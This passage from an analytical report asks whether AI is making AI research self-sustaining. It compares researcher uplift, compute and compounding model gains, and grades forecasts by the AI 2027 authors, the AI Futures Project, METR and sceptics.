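Comparing researcher uplift with the pace of progress could help show whether compute is a bottleneck. Suppose uplift rises from 3 to 10 while experiment compute stays on its old trend. If labour and compute are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, software progress should become about 1.8 times as fast. If the elasticity is 0.5, it should become only 1.2 times as fast. High uplift with a flat pace therefore suggests a bottleneck, provided the uplift is real. Staff estimates are too unreliable to establish that, so a company would need a controlled trial or evidence that teams were finishing more projects. It would also have to wait for at least one new model.

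Even then, AI could be contributing while the pace stayed flat. Cotra argues that uplift has to grow just to maintain a faster pace, so a flat pace would show only that uplift was not growing fast enough to raise the pace further.

The second pair of measures is the compute a company uses for internal inference for research and the compute it uses for experiments. If a company runs many more agents but its experiment compute grows no faster than before, any further acceleration is unlikely to have come from extra experiments. Seeing this pattern would remove much of the ambiguity that Tadepalli found in Anthropic's acceleration. The baseline for experiment compute is its old growth trend because the company was already adding chips every year.

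| Internal inference | Experiment compute | Pace | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Old trend | Keeps rising | AI labour is making up for scarce compute, as the self-sustaining branch requires |
| Rises | Old trend | Flat | Compute, judgement or a shortage of good ideas is a bottleneck |
| Rises | Faster than before | Rises | Unclear, since the company may have bought the acceleration |
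| Flat | Old trend | Rises | More efficient agents, or better methods found by people |

The third pair concerns whether agents choose research directions as well as carry them out. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute a company gives to experiments designed mainly by AI and to those designed mainly by people. This should be fairly hard to fake, because a company that gives scarce compute to bad ideas falls behind its rivals. They also suggest counting the improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. If AI carries out nearly all experiments but designs few of them, human judgement could still limit the pace. If AI also designs a growing share of experiments, and these succeed about as often as those designed by people, human judgement is becoming less of a bottleneck.

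AI research might not become self-sustaining even if it no longer needed human judgement. In another of CSET's scenarios, the "fizzle", AI automates more and more of the research, but each round of work yields too little improvement to speed up the next. A company in a fizzle could match one in a self-sustaining process on every measure of automation and differ only in pace. All three pairs also require figures that mostly only the companies have.

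### A single step or a compounding process

After the pace of AI progress doubles once, it could stay at the new level or keep rising. A one-time improvement to research, such as AI removing the wait for someone to write code, raises progress to a new steady rate. In a compounding process, the better models that result speed up research again. Comparing one earlier period with one later period shows the same doubling in both cases.

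Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and after the step each one scores 8 points higher on a capabilities index than the last. In the compounding case, each gain is 25% larger than the one before, so the next three gains are 10, 12.5 and 15.6 points. Test scores are noisy and the starting pace is uncertain too, so suppose that a prediction of the total gain has a standard error of 3 points after one generation, 4.5 after two and 6 after three. If the total comes out exactly as the compounding case predicts, the likelihood ratio in its favour is:

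likelihood ratio = e^(gap² / (2 × standard error²))

The gap is the difference between the two predicted totals. The last column again starts from a 25% chance of compounding.

| Further generations | Total gain with a step | Total gain with compounding | Likelihood ratio | New chance of compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 2 | 16 | 22.5 | 2.8 | 49% |
| 3 | 24 | 38.1 | 16 | 84% |

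One more model would hardly help tell the scenarios apart, two would leave the question open, and three, after about a year, would come close to settling it. Slower compounding takes longer to detect. If each gain were only 10% larger than the last, the ratio after three generations would be 1.4. The ratio of 16 is too high for deciding between the branches, because a company's gains could compound for three generations and then hit a bottleneck, so the first table used 6. Toner and colleagues similarly point out that an observer who has seen no bottleneck can't tell whether none exists or one hasn't started to matter yet.

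In spring 2026, after Mythos had jumped ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, Todd listed signs to watch, including whether the next one or two big releases would also beat the trend. He called the next three months crucial, but the best scores on the public index did not clearly rise above the old trend until November. Someone who stopped watching after three months would probably have concluded that nothing had changed.

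Access to internal models lets an observer tell the scenarios apart sooner, but the observer also needs to know how much compute went into each model and whether the company deliberately delayed any of them. A company that trained each new model with a larger share of its chips could produce the same rising gains for a while without any help from AI.

### How the forecasters did

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it set out dates and numbers in advance. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published the scenario, but their median dates were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's account of the project, describes the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

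In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* puts the multiplier at 5 in March 2027, when AI can do the work of the best human coder on AI research. By its estimate, people working without AI would most likely need about four more years to build an AI that matches the best human researcher. At five times the speed, that work would take under ten months, and less if the multiplier keeps rising. In the scenario, it reaches 10 by mid-2027.

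For most of the following 18 months, progress seemed to be behind this schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found quantitative measures advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Individual measures differed widely, with revenue at about 80% of what they had predicted but their estimate of uplift at only 17%. Uplift was the measure most relevant to whether progress would accelerate itself, and the hardest to estimate.

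The AI Futures Project's forecasters have changed direction several times, in response to different indicators each time. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the new model predicted smaller speed-ups before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Faster growth in time horizons and the performance of Opus 4.6 were important reasons.

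By August the group preferred coding uplift to time horizons, because nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to full coding automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo's central inputs were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the added part, and full automation at an uplift of 20. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings and puts full automation in May 2028.

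The simple extrapolation is very sensitive to its inputs. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested an uplift of 4 and, after an adjustment for Mythos being above trend, a doubling time of about three and a half months. With those figures as the starting point in August, the same calculation gives May 2027. The group does not take the surveys literally but argues that a constant bias would not affect the trend much. However, the surveys covered different groups of staff.

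METR's doubling estimate in November then shifted the forecasts much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret it as AI making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

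The five-month lead depends on how one compares the figures. The scenario's multipliers cover only algorithmic progress, while the 1.7 figure covers overall progress. If software supplies two-thirds of progress, an overall multiplier of 1.7 implies a software multiplier of about 2. The scenario reaches that level between early 2026 and January 2027, so by this simple conversion, actual progress roughly matches the scenario's schedule.

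Lifland and colleagues also used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
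| Trend in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the company was having an unusual year, those methods could all be wrong for the same reason. The full model also gave a later date when the forecasters added the condition that AI's factor had been 1.2 in May, because this implied that AI's effect was growing more slowly than in most runs that reached 1.7 in November.

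Those two readings also allow a test in May 2027. AI's contribution rose from 0.2 to 0.7 times the old pace in six months. If it grows by the same factor again, AI progress in May will be about 3.5 times as fast as the old pace. If it grows by the same amount, progress will be 2.2 times as fast, and if November's rise was a one-time jump, it will be about 1.7 times as fast. METR's current uncertainty is too wide to separate 1.7 from 2.2 reliably, but 3.5 should be distinguishable from both.

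Ryan Greenblatt's expectation for 2026, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, was also well below METR's central estimate. His earlier forecasting shows why a missing signal can mislead. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had thought very fast progress in 2025 might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, but he saw no very large jumps. These results were good evidence against explosive progress in 2025 but weak evidence about late 2026.

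His 2026 forecast has not clearly failed either. METR said it would not be surprised by a true overall factor of 1.3 or 3. If we treat that range as an 80% interval, the estimate favours a factor of 2 over one of 1.25 by only about 3 to 1. That ratio would raise a 4% chance to about 11%. The AI Futures Project's much larger change makes sense if its members already doubted their model, or if they gave a lot of weight to the evidence METR had seen but could not publish. They say other evidence influenced them too, but that METR's assessment was the biggest single source.

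### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics can accept that the pace has risen and still doubt that AI will keep raising it. Some attribute the recent gains, like those of 2024, to methods such as reinforcement learning, and expect the pace to fall once companies can no longer scale those methods up. METR's finding that training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration counts against the simplest version of this argument. But companies could have found many easy improvements to a young method. Those gains would look like software progress until the easy improvements ran out.

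Naam argues instead from how well AI does real research work inside companies. On September 1, a projection from benchmark scores gave the best models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those at about 12 and 9 minutes.

The level of OpenAI's figure does not separate the scenarios very well. Agents that often fail on short tasks could still speed up research if rerunning them is cheap and people can spot the failures quickly. The figure's slow growth from June to October is much stronger evidence, because if progress were self-sustaining, each generation of agents should be better at real research. If four months of slow growth had a 20% chance under self-sustaining progress and a 60% chance under a bottleneck, observing it would lower the probability of self-sustaining progress from 25% to 10%.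 A full year of slow growth would be considerably stronger evidence.

The sceptics' record is a reason for caution about forecasts of slow progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. A single period doesn't show that the next forecast of slow progress will be wrong, but it makes a very low starting probability for rapid progress hard to defend.

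Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's estimate concerns Anthropic, so both could be right if Anthropic is well ahead. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. A series of internal time horizons for 2026 would be especially useful. If Anthropic's horizon on real research had also grown slowly, it would be hard to believe that AI caused most of the company's acceleration. If it had grown several times faster than OpenAI's, the sceptics would lose their best evidence about the company where a self-sustaining process seems most likely to start.
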